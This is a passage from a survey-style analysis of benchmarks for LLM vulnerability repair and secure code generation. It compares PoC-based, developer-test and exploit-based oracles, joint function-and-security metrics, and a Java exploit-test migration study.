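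In Le and colleagues' results, the developer-test rate rose by 17 percentage points from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, while the PoC rate rose by 12.5. These figures don't support their claim that the developer-test rate improved "much more slowly" than the PoC rate. Their broader point still holds because the developer-test rate started much lower. About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the PoC still failed the developer's test. A benchmark that used only the PoC would be nearly solved at 90% and would soon stop distinguishing between good models.

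### One attempt at a Java function

Garg and Degiovanni (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, gave the models much less information. "One-shot" again means one attempt, and the test was zero-shot. Each of 14 models received a single vulnerable Java function and an instruction to fix the vulnerability, change nothing else and reply with only the function. The models saw no CVE description, other files or tests.

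Garg and Degiovanni counted a patch as successful if the project compiled and passed the proof-of-concept (PoC) tests, which fail on the vulnerable version. They did not require the project's other tests to pass, so a patch that broke another feature could still count as a success.

Garg and Degiovanni used 15 real vulnerabilities and 41 artificial ones. Earlier researchers had created the artificial ones by making small changes to the fixed code that cancelled the fix. In one case, the official fix checks a web address for characters that would give access to forbidden folders, and the artificial version applies that check to the wrong variable. The earlier researchers had generated thousands of such changes, but only about 4% made the same tests fail in the same way as the real flaw, and Garg and Degiovanni used only those.

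| Model | Real (of 15) | Artificial (of 41) | All (of 56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-4 (0613 version) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 2 | 6 |
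| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106 version) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The scores are too close to rank the models below the top two. GPT-4o fixed one fewer vulnerability than either of the small Mistral 7B models, and a second run could easily have reversed the order.

Every model fixed a larger share of the real vulnerabilities than of the artificial ones. Across all models, 33% of attempts on the real vulnerabilities succeeded, compared with 7% on the artificial ones. Of the 15 real vulnerabilities, 8 (53%) were fixed by at least one model, as were 10 of the 41 artificial ones (24%). Garg and Degiovanni conclude that the models generalise poorly beyond familiar patterns. The real CVEs date from 2013 to 2019, so the official fixes may also have been in the models' training data.

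However, the sample exaggerates the difference. Ten of the artificial cases are variants of one CVE and seven are variants of another, and no model fixed any of these 17. The models fixed 10 of the other 24 artificial cases (42%), which is not far from the 53% they fixed among the real cases, given that there were only 15 of those.

The models mostly fixed the same real vulnerabilities. All 14 together fixed eight, and Mistral 8x7B fixed seven of those. Only two of the 56 vulnerabilities, one real and one artificial, were fixed by only one model. Running several of these models on the same function would therefore have fixed few additional vulnerabilities.

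The set-up limited which vulnerabilities the models could fix. CVE-2013-5960 involves an outdated encryption mode, and the official patch changes two lines. All 14 models made the same two changes. No model fixed CVE-2017-5662, which needs both a code change and a newer version of a library, specified in a separate project file. The prompt asked only for the function, so no answer in the requested form could have passed.

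### What happens under stricter oracles

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *VulnRepairEval* that unit tests are too lenient for security and that a patch should have to defeat a working exploit. They collected 23 Python CVEs with public exploits and ran each exploit on the original software and on a copy with the model's patch. A repair counted if the exploit worked on the original and failed on the patched copy.

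Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 12 models, repairing 5 of 23 cases (21.7%). DeepSeek-R1 repaired four, DeepSeek-V3 three and GPT-4o none. These low scores only partly reflect repair ability, because each model also had to find the flaw in a whole source file without knowing what kind of flaw it was, then write its patch in a strict format. DeepSeek-V3 classified 20 of the 23 cases as safe, and its patches for the other three all stopped the exploit. GPT-4o found no flaw in 11 cases, and none of its patches for the other 12 applied cleanly.

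The oracle in VulnRepairEval doesn't test whether the program still works, so it is also less strict than it sounds. When Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 as an agent, its repairs rose from three to six, but they noticed that the agent tended to filter suspicious input instead of correcting the program's logic. This blocked the exploit but did not always remove the cause. They describe the failure of the original PoC as "necessary, not sufficient" for a real fix.

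An evaluator has to score the same patches with and without a second check to see what it adds. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this for 230 CVEs in Go, JavaScript and Python, using a proof-of-concept test for each CVE and unit tests for the affected features. By default, the model received the vulnerable function, a description of the flaw and one example of an earlier fix for the same type of weakness, which makes the test one-shot in the GPT-3 paper's sense. Without the description and the example, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 41 repairs to 25 and GPT-4.1 from 43 to 22, so each repaired only about a tenth of the CVEs.

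*Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 Python vulnerabilities, each of which had to have an exploit test and a set of functional tests to be included. The exploit test fails before the official fix and passes after it, while the functional tests pass on both versions. Two of the authors read every patch that passed all the tests and judged whether it was equivalent to the official fix. Models with a direct prompt saw the vulnerable file, the CVE number and the line numbers that the official fix had changed. Agents received the same hints and could also run the project and its tests.

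| Benchmark | Model or agent | Passed the exploit test | Also passed functional tests | Judged correct by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchEval (230) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 | 52 | – |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 53 | 41 | – |
| | GPT-4.1 | 51 | 43 | – |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 44 | – |
| | SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61 | 53 | – |
| Vul4Py (100) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| | GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
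| | OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | 51 | 43 | 41 |
| | Trae Agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 30 | 29 |
| | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 27 | 24 | 22 |

Adding functional tests can change the models' ranking as well as their scores. On PatchEval, DeepSeek-V3 has six more successful repairs than DeepSeek-R1 when only the exploit test counts, but three fewer when patches must also pass the functional tests. Nearly a quarter of V3's patches that passed the exploit test failed the functional tests, compared with about 6% of R1's. Wei and colleagues also asked two language models to judge the patches by reading them. These models often missed syntax errors and accepted patches that only looked like the official fix.

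On Vul4Py, 119 patches from all six methods passed the exploit test. Of these, 15 failed the functional tests, and the two readers judged 98 of the remaining 104 (94%) correct. This seems hard to reconcile with Le and colleagues' finding that a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the PoC failed the developer's test.

Much of the difference probably comes from how each study defines an exploit or a PoC. In Vul4Py, the exploit test comes from the maintainers' fix, which makes it a developer's test in Le and colleagues' terms. Most of PatchEval's PoCs also come from public tests of this kind. In Le and colleagues' C and C++ cases, the PoC is just an input that crashes the program and doesn't specify the correct result. Interpreting a "PoC pass rate" therefore requires knowing who wrote the PoC and what it checks.

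Judging patches only by whether they stop a crash-based PoC still overstates success with newer agents. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original PoC in 97.2% of tasks. In 81.7%, its patch also withstood other inputs that trigger the same flaw. Only 59.2% of its patches passed this check and also preserved the program's normal behaviour. Across the 11 agents, relying on the PoC alone inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average.

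Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. The compiler prepared a function's arguments wrongly, and the program crashed later, when another component read them. An agent added a check where the program crashed. That stopped the reported crash, but the compiler still made the same mistake, so similar calls could still crash and others would silently use the wrong data. PatchBench contains only vulnerabilities whose official fix is away from the crash site. Patches like this one are therefore more likely to fail on this benchmark, and the gap is probably smaller for vulnerabilities in general.

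*P2Patch* (2026), which covers 101 CVEs in C, C++ and Java, also reports that accepted patches can be incomplete. Further testing got past an accepted patch in 41% of runs.

### Good patches that fail the developer's test

A developer's test is based on one team's fix, so it may reject a patch that solves the problem in another valid way. Wu, Feng and colleagues point out that a test can depend on a particular interface or message. For example, the maintainers' fix might refuse a dangerous input with one error message, while a model's patch refuses it with another. Both programs are safe, but a test that checks for the exact message will fail the model's version. The model isn't given the test, and the bug report may not include the expected wording.

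In the PHP case, by contrast, converting "0" to a number is part of how range() should work, and any good fix would preserve it. But Le and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their argument, so it doesn't show how many of the other failures are equally clear.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that some developer tests may be too narrow or incomplete. They left out bugs whose official fix added no meaningful test, and they used the maintainers' tests instead of writing their own. They treat a pass as evidence that a patch is close to what the maintainers wanted, but not as proof that it is correct. They recommend publishing the PoC rate and the developer-test rate together, with the developer-test rate as a lower bound on patch quality.

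They also found that a correct patch can be recorded as a failure because of a conflict in the test files. In one Go project, an agent fixed the bug and then updated the project's test file. The evaluation software couldn't add the developer's test to the altered file, so it recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run. Le and colleagues' software now restores the test files before it adds the developer's test.

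The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the problem is, because the three experiments count the patches that fail the developer's test without separating wrong patches from valid alternatives. Vul4Py has the same gap. Bui and colleagues think some of the 15 patches that failed their functional tests may have been correct, but they read only the patches that passed.

PatchBench gives better evidence that much of the gap is real. GPT-5.6 Sol's score in Codex falls from 97.2% to 81.7% because some of its patches still fail on inputs that trigger the original flaw, which rules them out as valid alternatives. The further fall to 59.2% is more open to dispute because it depends on a comparison with a reference patch. Shen and colleagues reduced the risk of rejecting valid patches by comparing the program's final output instead of its internal steps, and by checking the reference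 patches by hand, since official fixes can be wrong.

For Opus 4.7 on the 112 bugs, the true share of good patches is probably between the developer-test rate of 61% and the PoC rate of 90%. It could be below 61%, since a patch can pass an incomplete developer test and still be wrong. An expert could narrow the range by reading the 33 patches that passed one check and failed the other. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but too slow for large backlogs, though 33 patches would be few enough to review.

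## Writing secure code when the request does not mention security

A developer who asks for new code usually says only what it should do. Tests of secure code generation copy this with prompts that describe the program's purpose without mentioning security. The evaluator then checks whether the output works and whether it contains a known type of weakness. In a repair test, by contrast, the evaluator tells the model that the code has a flaw.

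*SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn et al., 2026) gives an example from CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 94 such tasks in C and Python. The prompt is the start of a C program that should read a directory name from the user and list the directory's contents with a standard system command. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B wrote code that inserts the name into the command and passes it to the system's command shell. The program works for ordinary names, but a shell interprets some characters as instructions, so a hostile name could make it run other commands too. This weakness is called CWE-78, or OS command injection, and the prompt contained no warning about it.

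"Asleep at the Keyboard?", an early study of this kind by Pearce and colleagues, found vulnerabilities in 40% of 1,689 programs generated with GitHub Copilot (cited in Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, *TOSSS*, 2026).

### Counting function and security together

A program that does nothing is usually secure. Suppose that three models write ten programs each, with these invented results:

| | Works, secure | Works, insecure | Broken, secure | Broken, insecure | Functional rate | Secure rate | Both |
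|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

An evaluator has to apply the functional and security checks to the same program and count how many programs pass both. Model C has the best secure rate, but it writes only empty functions. Models A and B have the same functional rate and the same secure rate, but A produces three times as many programs that are both working and secure. If *F* is the functional rate and *S* the secure rate, the joint rate can be anything from the larger of zero and *F* + *S* − 1 up to the smaller of *F* and *S*.

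Gadey and colleagues score five programs per task on four measures and average each measure over the tasks. Pass@1 is the share of programs that pass the functional tests, Secure Rate is the share that pass the security check, and SecurePass@1 is the share that pass both. Secure@Pass1 is the share of working programs that are secure, and a task with no working program counts as zero, so Secure@Pass1 can never be lower than SecurePass@1. For Gemma 4 with a plain prompt, however, the published Secure@Pass1 is 64.5% and the published SecurePass@1 is 64.7%, so at least one of these figures must be slightly wrong.

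Other benchmarks use different names and sometimes different denominators. CWEval's F&S@1 is the same as SecurePass@1, but CWEval's Sec@1 leaves out programs that don't compile.

Some published results look a little like Model C's. INDICT uses two AI critics to comment on a draft, one on its safety and the other on its helpfulness. In results that Gadey and colleagues cite, INDICT raised the Secure Rate of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on CodeGuard+ from 68.7% to 84.4%. But the share of programs that worked fell from 85.1% to 48.1%, and the share that passed both checks fell from 61.3% to 40.4%. So 44% of INDICT's programs passed the security check but did not work.

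### Ways of judging security

Damie and colleagues list 15 benchmarks for secure coding. Ten rely at least partly on a static analyser, which uses rules to look for flaws in source code without running it. This takes little effort, but the analyser can only find the patterns its rules describe, and it raises false alarms. In *RealSec-bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 alerts from the analyser CodeQL by hand and found that only 45% were real. They then had several language models discuss each alert and another decide whether to keep it. After this step, 82% of the remaining alerts were real, and 98% of the real flaws had been kept. But the models review only what CodeQL flags, so code with a flaw that CodeQL misses still counts as secure.

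A security test runs the program and tries to make it misbehave. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) ask models to write complete back ends, the server side of web applications, then run functional tests and try actual exploits on each one. The benchmark covers 13 types of weakness. A successful exploit is strong evidence of a flaw, but a failed one rules out little because each scenario has only one to four security tests (Farinha, 2026, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*).

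TOSSS has models choose between existing versions of a function, which avoids the problem of checking new code. Damie and colleagues showed 14 models 500 functions in C or C++ and 500 in Java, each in versions from before and after the fix for a CVE, and asked them to select one. The basic prompt gave no criterion for the choice. GPT-5.4 chose the fixed version for 86.6% of the C and C++ functions and 84.6% of the Java ones. DeepSeek V3.2 did so for 65.2% and 65.6%, and Mistral Large 2512 for 48.0% and 48.8%, close to the 50% expected from random choice.

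These scores look much better than those from the paired tests, where DeepSeek-V3.2 had a net score of under three points. In TOSSS, though, the model sees both versions at once, so it could score well just by preferring longer code. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, the fixed version was longer 87.5% of the time, so always choosing the longer one would have scored higher there than GPT-5.4 did on TOSSS. The TOSSS functions come from a different dataset, and Damie and colleagues compare the models only with random guessing, so it is unclear how much code length contributes to the TOSSS scores.

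Damie and colleagues argue that a model that can't recognise the secure version is unlikely to write one. That is plausible, but choosing the secure version is weaker evidence that a model will write one, because it can prefer the function with the extra check and still leave that check out of its own code.

### What models write by default

CWEval has 119 short tasks in five languages, each with tests for function and for one target CWE. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MACGen*, ran it with plain prompts on six models. Farinha ran BaxBench's 28 scenarios in a single Python framework, with one attempt per scenario. Together with the CodeGuard+ results, their figures allow a rough comparison:

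| Benchmark | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGuard+ | Gemma 4 31B | 93.6% | 64.7% | 69% |
| CodeGuard+ | Qwen3.6 35B | 88.1% | 63.2% | 72% |
| CWEval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9% | 51.3% | 60% |
| CWEval | GPT-4o | 80.7% | 50.4% | 63% |
| CWEval | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 65.5% | 34.5% | 53% |
| BaxBench (28 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.9% | 60.7% | 65% |

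The functional rates vary a good deal, but in every row between half and three quarters of the working programs are secure. The benchmarks use tasks chosen because an obvious solution is likely to have a flaw, so these results don't imply that a third of all AI-written code is vulnerable. None of the models tested is among the strongest of December 2026.

BaxBench gives some idea of progress. When Vero and colleagues published it, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs for 62% of the full 392 tasks, which combine the 28 scenarios with 14 frameworks. On average, exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. In Farinha's run, Opus 4.5 wrote working programs far more often than o1 had, and 65% of them withstood the exploits, somewhat better than the earlier average. But that run used a popular framework, and models do worse in less popular ones.

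A benchmark's format can also lower scores. BaxBench gives the model a technical specification of the server's interface and expects the whole application in one answer. *SecPI* (2026) reports that reasoning models that were otherwise good at coding scored very low on BaxBench, and suggests this unusual format as a possible cause. Its researchers trained their models on 6,776 tasks in the same format before testing a security method on them.

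Two security companies publish results for newer models. Veracode's 2026 report, *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, gives a security pass rate of 56% on average and 68% for GPT-5.5, but includes no functional tests. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on GPT-5.5, scored 84.9% for function and 24.0% for security on Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*.

Scores are much lower on RealSec-bench, which has 105 tasks from 30 real Java projects. Wang and colleagues ran CodeQL on popular projects and kept functions that compiled, had a confirmed flaw and had at least one unit test. A language model then rewrote each function's description to remove any hint of the flaw, and programmers checked the new descriptions. The prompt does not mention security. It includes one solved example to show the format, so the test is one-shot in the GPT-3 paper's sense.

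With a single attempt, no model passed both checks on more than 6% of tasks. With the most attempts Wang and colleagues allowed, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each solved eight tasks (7.6%), GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B each solved seven (6.7%), and DeepSeek-V3 solved six (5.7%). A difference of two tasks is too small to rank the models.

Most of these failures have little to do with security. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest functional rate with one attempt, at 16.2%, so at least 88 of each model's 105 programs did not work, whether or not they were secure. A function in a large project often depends on code elsewhere in the repository, which the basic prompt does not include. When Wang and colleagues added related code to the prompt, functional scores rose but security hardly changed.

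The mix of flaws also affects the result. In 56% of the tasks, the flaw is log injection, where a program writes unfiltered user input to its log. More severe flaws, such as command injection, appear in one task each. On the 18 tasks involving cryptography or web security, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote seven working functions, none of them secure. GPT-4.1 did best on general code quality, where it solved four of five tasks. Those four account for most of its successes on a single attempt.

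*SECODEPLT* (2024) starts with tasks that its researchers wrote or collected, each with vulnerable code, fixed code and tests, and uses a language model to reword the tasks and rename parts of the code. This produced more than 5,900 samples covering 44 types of weakness, and the changes make memorised answers less useful. The benchmark classifies each output as incorrect, correct but insecure, or correct and secure, so a program that does nothing can't earn credit for security. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini did best of the six models, but more than half of their C and C++ programs and around 40% of their Java programs were incorrect. As in RealSec-bench, functional failures limit how much the test can show about security on code from real projects.

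### What changes when the prompt mentions security

A prompt that doesn't mention security measures how a model behaves by default, when developers don't think to ask for secure code, but not how well it can write secure code when asked. Farinha distinguishes a capability failure, where the model can't implement a protection, from a specification failure, where it could have but didn't infer that the task called for it. A score from such a prompt doesn't distinguish between the two.

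Repeating the test with a security reminder helps to separate specification failures from capability failures. One version of the BaxBench prompt names the weaknesses the tests will check for. In published results that Farinha cites, this reminder raised the share of Claude Opus 4.5's programs that were both correct and secure from 56.1% to 68.6%. Those 12.5 points were specification failures, since the model could write the secure version once it knew what to avoid. With the reminder, 81% of programs worked, so about 12% of all programs worked but were still insecure even though the prompt had named the weakness. These look more like capability failures.

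Few developers could write such a reminder, because they would need to know the likely flaws in advance. Vero and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on what prompting can achieve. SEEK tries to supply the same information automatically. Gemma 4 first predicts which CWEs the request might lead to and sketches the likely mistakes. The system then searches 964 examples of real fixes, arranged by CWE, and Gemma 4 discards the irrelevant matches. The model that writes the code receives up to four examples with the original request. On CodeGuard+, the scores changed as follows:

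| Model | Works | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6% → 89.6% | 68.9% → 85.5% | 64.7% → 77.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.8% → 81.1% | 65.3% → 72.1% | 55.5% → 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 85.1% → 81.7% | 68.7% → 83.0% | 61.3% → 69.6% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 88.1% → 82.1% | 69.5% → 78.2% | 60.9% → 65.3% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 88.1% → 87.9% | 68.7% → 76.4% | 63.2% → 68.5% |

The joint score rose for every model, by 4.5 to 12.8 points. For all except Gemma 3, it rose less than the secure rate did. Of the 470 programs Gemma 4 wrote in each condition, the number that worked but were insecure fell from 136 to 57, while the number that were secure but broken rose from 20 to 38.

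It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the retrieved examples. Gadey and colleagues did not report results for a prompt that simply asked for secure code, and the other four models received hints that Gemma 4 had chosen. Gemma 4 still reached 73.4% with an ordinary similarity search instead of one organized by CWE, so organizing the search by CWE accounts for about four points of its 12.8-point gain. SEEK also scored 85.2% on 23 tasks whose CWE had no example in the collection. Related examples may be enough, or those tasks may just be easier, and there is no plain-prompt score for them that would help tell which.

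General advice works less reliably than specific warnings. When Wang and colleagues added five secure-coding principles to the RealSec-bench prompt, the joint scores of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 improved, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's functional rate fell from 16.2% to 9.5%. On CWEval, Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o with SecGuide, a method that retrieves security guidelines. GPT-4o's functional rate fell from 80.7% to 33.6%, its secure rate stayed at about 54%, and its joint score fell from 50.4% to 29.4%. Their own system, MACGen, plans the program, identifies likely weaknesses, writes the code and reviews it. With GPT-4o, MACGen reached a joint score of 70.6%, or 84 tasks compared with 60 for GPT-4o alone. Some of that gain comes from the extra steps, but the result shows that GPT-4o can write considerably more secure code than it does by default.

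SECODEPLT's optional reminder points to the weakness in each task, for example by stressing access controls where a program might omit them. It improved results in all the languages tested. In TOSSS, the reminder was only a request for the more secure version, and average scores rose by two to three percentage points. GPT-5.4's scores barely changed, while those of Codestral, a model built for coding, dropped by about seven points in both sets.

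Some direct evidence also suggests that the warning has to be relevant. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tests BRACE, a method that warns the model about risks likely to arise in the task. In one comparison on Python code, 90.8% of programs were safe with these warnings, compared with 40.1% with warnings about random CWEs. These figures don't measure whether the programs worked. On BaxBench, which tests both security and function, BRACE improved security but modestly reduced function.

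Some of that cost may come from the tests. Farinha had an agent select security requirements from a general manual, without knowing what BaxBench would check, and added them to the prompt for Opus 4.5:

| Prompt | Works | Works and is secure | Security not assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 26 of 28 | 17 of 28 | 5 |
| With requirements from the manual | 21 of 28 | 18 of 28 | 10 |
| Naming the tested weaknesses | 27 of 28 | 23 of 28 | 7 |

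With the manual's requirements, 86% of the working programs were secure, up from 65%, but the total number of secure, working programs rose by only one. Six programs failed functional tests that the plain-prompt versions had passed. Two had ordinary bugs, and the other four were stricter than the tests allowed. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used a five-character password, and another would not start with the short secret key the benchmark supplied.

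Farinha wrote the manual and judged the causes of the failures alone, and 28 tasks are too few to detect a moderate effect. Even so, the password example shows that code can fail a functional test because it follows good security practice, so a drop in the functional rate after a security reminder doesn't always mean the code got worse.

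## Language models against IDE quick fixes and a test-repair model

Programmers already have tools for repairing tests that break when the code they call changes, so an evaluator can compare a language model with those tools on the same security tasks. *Diffploit* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2025) does this for Java libraries, comparing GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 with an IDE's quick fixes and a small model that other researchers had fine-tuned to repair broken tests.

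### Finding out which releases are affected

A library can have hundreds of releases, and a flaw may affect only some of them. Developers look up the affected releases in public databases, which contain errors. For *A Large-scale Empirical Study on the Generalizability of Disclosed Java Library Vulnerability Exploits* (2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, Chen, Zhan and colleagues worked out by hand which of 28,150 releases were affected. The five databases they compared each listed between 70% and 91% of the affected releases, and between 6% and 11% of the releases in each database's list were not affected.

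A published test that shows the flaw, a form of PoC, gives more direct evidence. Chen, Zhan and colleagues ran such tests unchanged on every release. The tests showed the flaw in 83% of the affected releases, and 99.3% of the releases they flagged were affected. They failed on the other 17% of affected releases, mostly because the library or the software around it had changed. A developer who sees only the failure can't tell whether the release is safe or the test is out of date.

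Chen and colleagues built their tasks from an older set of 102 Java CVEs, each with a test for one release and a list of affected releases. They ran each test on its listed releases and found 988 failures. Of these, 299 were on releases that were not affected, mostly because the older set had mislabelled early releases for two CVEs. That left 689 tasks from 30 CVEs in 26 libraries. Each task is to make a test work on one release where it failed, so an unchanged test always scores zero.

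A test usually contains an assertion, a line that states the expected result. A task counted as solved only if the updated test triggered the expected assertion in the same place and in the same way as on the original release, so compiling was not enough. Some results that do point to the flaw also counted as failures. For two CVEs, which together supply seven tasks, the program raised a different error from the expected one.

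All 689 releases are affected, so the scores measure only recall. They don't measure how often a method would produce a convincing test for a safe release, the equivalent of a false alarm.

### What each method could see and change

IntelliJ IDEA is an integrated development environment (IDE), a code editor with built-in tools for checking and running programs. When it detects a problem, it offers a correction called a quick fix. JetBrains' *Intention actions* gives the example of adding a missing import statement, which tells Java where to find a class. According to JetBrains, users can also have the editor add these statements automatically when there is only one candidate.

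These corrections follow rules that depend on the code and the errors the editor finds in it, not on what the test is meant to demonstrate. Chen and colleagues applied quick fixes and automatic imports until none were left, then ran the test. When the editor made many suggestions, they tried the top five.

The test-repair model is TaRGET, which Saboor Yaraghi, Holden and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Automated Test Case Repair Using Language Models*. It repairs ordinary software tests that fail because the program has changed, even though the program still works. In two earlier analyses, such tests accounted for 14% and 22% of all test failures. TaRGET's developers collected 45,373 repairs from 59 Java projects and fine-tuned the model on most of them. Their best version has 770 million parameters, which makes it much smaller than GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.

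TaRGET receives the broken test, with the lines that need repair already marked, and a selection of the changes to the program, all within 512 tokens. It proposes up to 40 replacements for the marked lines. It can't edit anything outside the test's functions, such as import statements or the project's build settings.

On its own benchmark, TaRGET produced at least one replacement identical to the developers' repair in 66.1% of cases. In 80.0% of cases, at least one replacement compiled and passed. The benchmark leaves out repairs that an IDE could make, such as updating a renamed method, so these scores are for the harder repairs. Chen and colleagues used the published model without training it further.

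GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were not fine-tuned for the task, and they were not given the differences in the library's code between the release where the test worked and the one where it failed. Chen and colleagues' system also uses DeepSeek-V3, but it supplies those differences, runs each attempt and lets the model try again. All five methods had five minutes per release.

### The published scores

| Method | Tasks solved (of 689) | Share |
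|---|---|---|
| IntelliJ IDEA | 156 | 22.6% |
| TaRGET | 222 | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o | 243 | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 263 | 38.1% |
| Full system, on DeepSeek-V3 | 580 | 84.2% |

According to the abstract, the full system outperforms TaRGET by 52.0% and IntelliJ IDEA by 61.6%. Both figures are differences in percentage points (84.2 minus 32.2 and 84.2 minus 22.6). The full system solved 2.6 times as many tasks as TaRGET and 3.7 times as many as IntelliJ IDEA. The body of the paper describes the lead over TaRGET as a "relative improvement" of 51.0%, which matches neither the percentage-point difference nor the ratio.

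The paper also lists results for each CVE. The four baseline columns add up to the published totals, but the full system's column adds up to 590 (85.6%) instead of 580. At least one of the full system's figures must be wrong, but the ten-task discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison.

For a rough comparison, two senior researchers in the follow-up study got failing tests working by hand on 1,885 of the 2,447 affected releases, or 77%. They averaged about 3 to 55 minutes per release, depending on the kind of problem. The 77% is not directly comparable with the 84.2% because the researchers had no five-minute limit and worked on different releases.

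Chen and colleagues used the updated tests to find 111 affected releases that were missing from GitHub's advisory database, and reported them. GitHub accepted 82, according to the paper's table (the text gives 57).

### The same results by vulnerability

The 689 tasks look like a large sample, but many of them ask for much the same repair on successive releases of one library. This table shows the 15 CVEs on which at least one baseline succeeded, with the other 15 combined:

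| CVE | Library | Tasks | IDEA | TaRGET | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-43797 | netty-codec-http | 86 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 86 |
| 2022-1848 | para-core | 84 | 21 | 0 | 84 | 23 | 84 |
| 2019-20444 | netty-codec-http | 71 | 65 | 65 | 1 | 65 | 71 |
| 2019-16869 | netty-codec-http | 71 | 65 | 65 | 1 | 65 | 71 |
| 2020-5421 | spring-web | 39 | 0 | 0 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
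| 2022-22968 | spring-context | 19 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 2019-10219 | hibernate-validator | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2021-21234 | spring-actuator-logview | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 2024-22257 | spring-security-core | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2022-23596 | junrar | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 2022-24197 | kernel | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2016-1000031 | commons-fileupload | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
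| 2017-1000487 | plexus-utils | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2017-8045 | spring-amqp | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2014-3625 | spring-webmvc | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 others | | 267 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 173 |
| **Total** | | **689** | **156** | **222** | **243** | **263** | **590** |

One library, netty-codec-http, supplies a third of the tasks but accounts for 210 of TaRGET's 222 successes and 130 of IntelliJ IDEA's 156. GPT-4o's successes are almost as concentrated, with 164 of 243 coming from CVE-2021-43797 and CVE-2022-1848. On the tasks outside those two CVEs, GPT-4o solved 15%, compared with 26% for IntelliJ IDEA, 27% for TaRGET and 46% for DeepSeek-V3.

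Each baseline usually solved either every release of a library or none. This happened in 104 of the 120 combinations of four baselines and 30 CVEs, and many of the rest came close. For each of the two netty-codec-http flaws from 2019, IntelliJ IDEA, TaRGET and DeepSeek-V3 all solved 65 of 71 releases, while GPT-4o solved one. Because the results are clustered in this way, the evidence is closer to 30 separate results than to 689.

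Averaging the success rate over CVEs gives each flaw the same weight, however many releases it affects. Averaging over libraries goes a step further and stops netty-codec-http from counting three times:

| | IDEA | TaRGET | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks, as published | 22.6% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 38.1% | 84.2% |
| Average per CVE | 9% | 16% | 31% | 44% | 75% |
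| Average per library | 5% | 11% | 31% | 42% | 71% |
| CVEs with at least one success | 4 | 5 | 13 | 14 | 23 |
| CVEs with every release solved | 0 | 2 | 7 | 11 | 21 |

When results are counted by CVE instead of by task, the methods stay in the same order, but the models' lead over the conventional tools grows. GPT-4o's lead over TaRGET grows from three percentage points to about 15, and DeepSeek-V3's grows from 6 to 28. TaRGET and the editor did well on a few flaws with many releases, while the models succeeded on a wider range of flaws.

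Which way of counting is better depends on the purpose. A database maintainer who wants to check as many releases as possible may care about the share of tasks. The average per CVE is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a method is likely to work on the next flaw, although it gives a flaw with one failing release as much weight as a flaw with 86.

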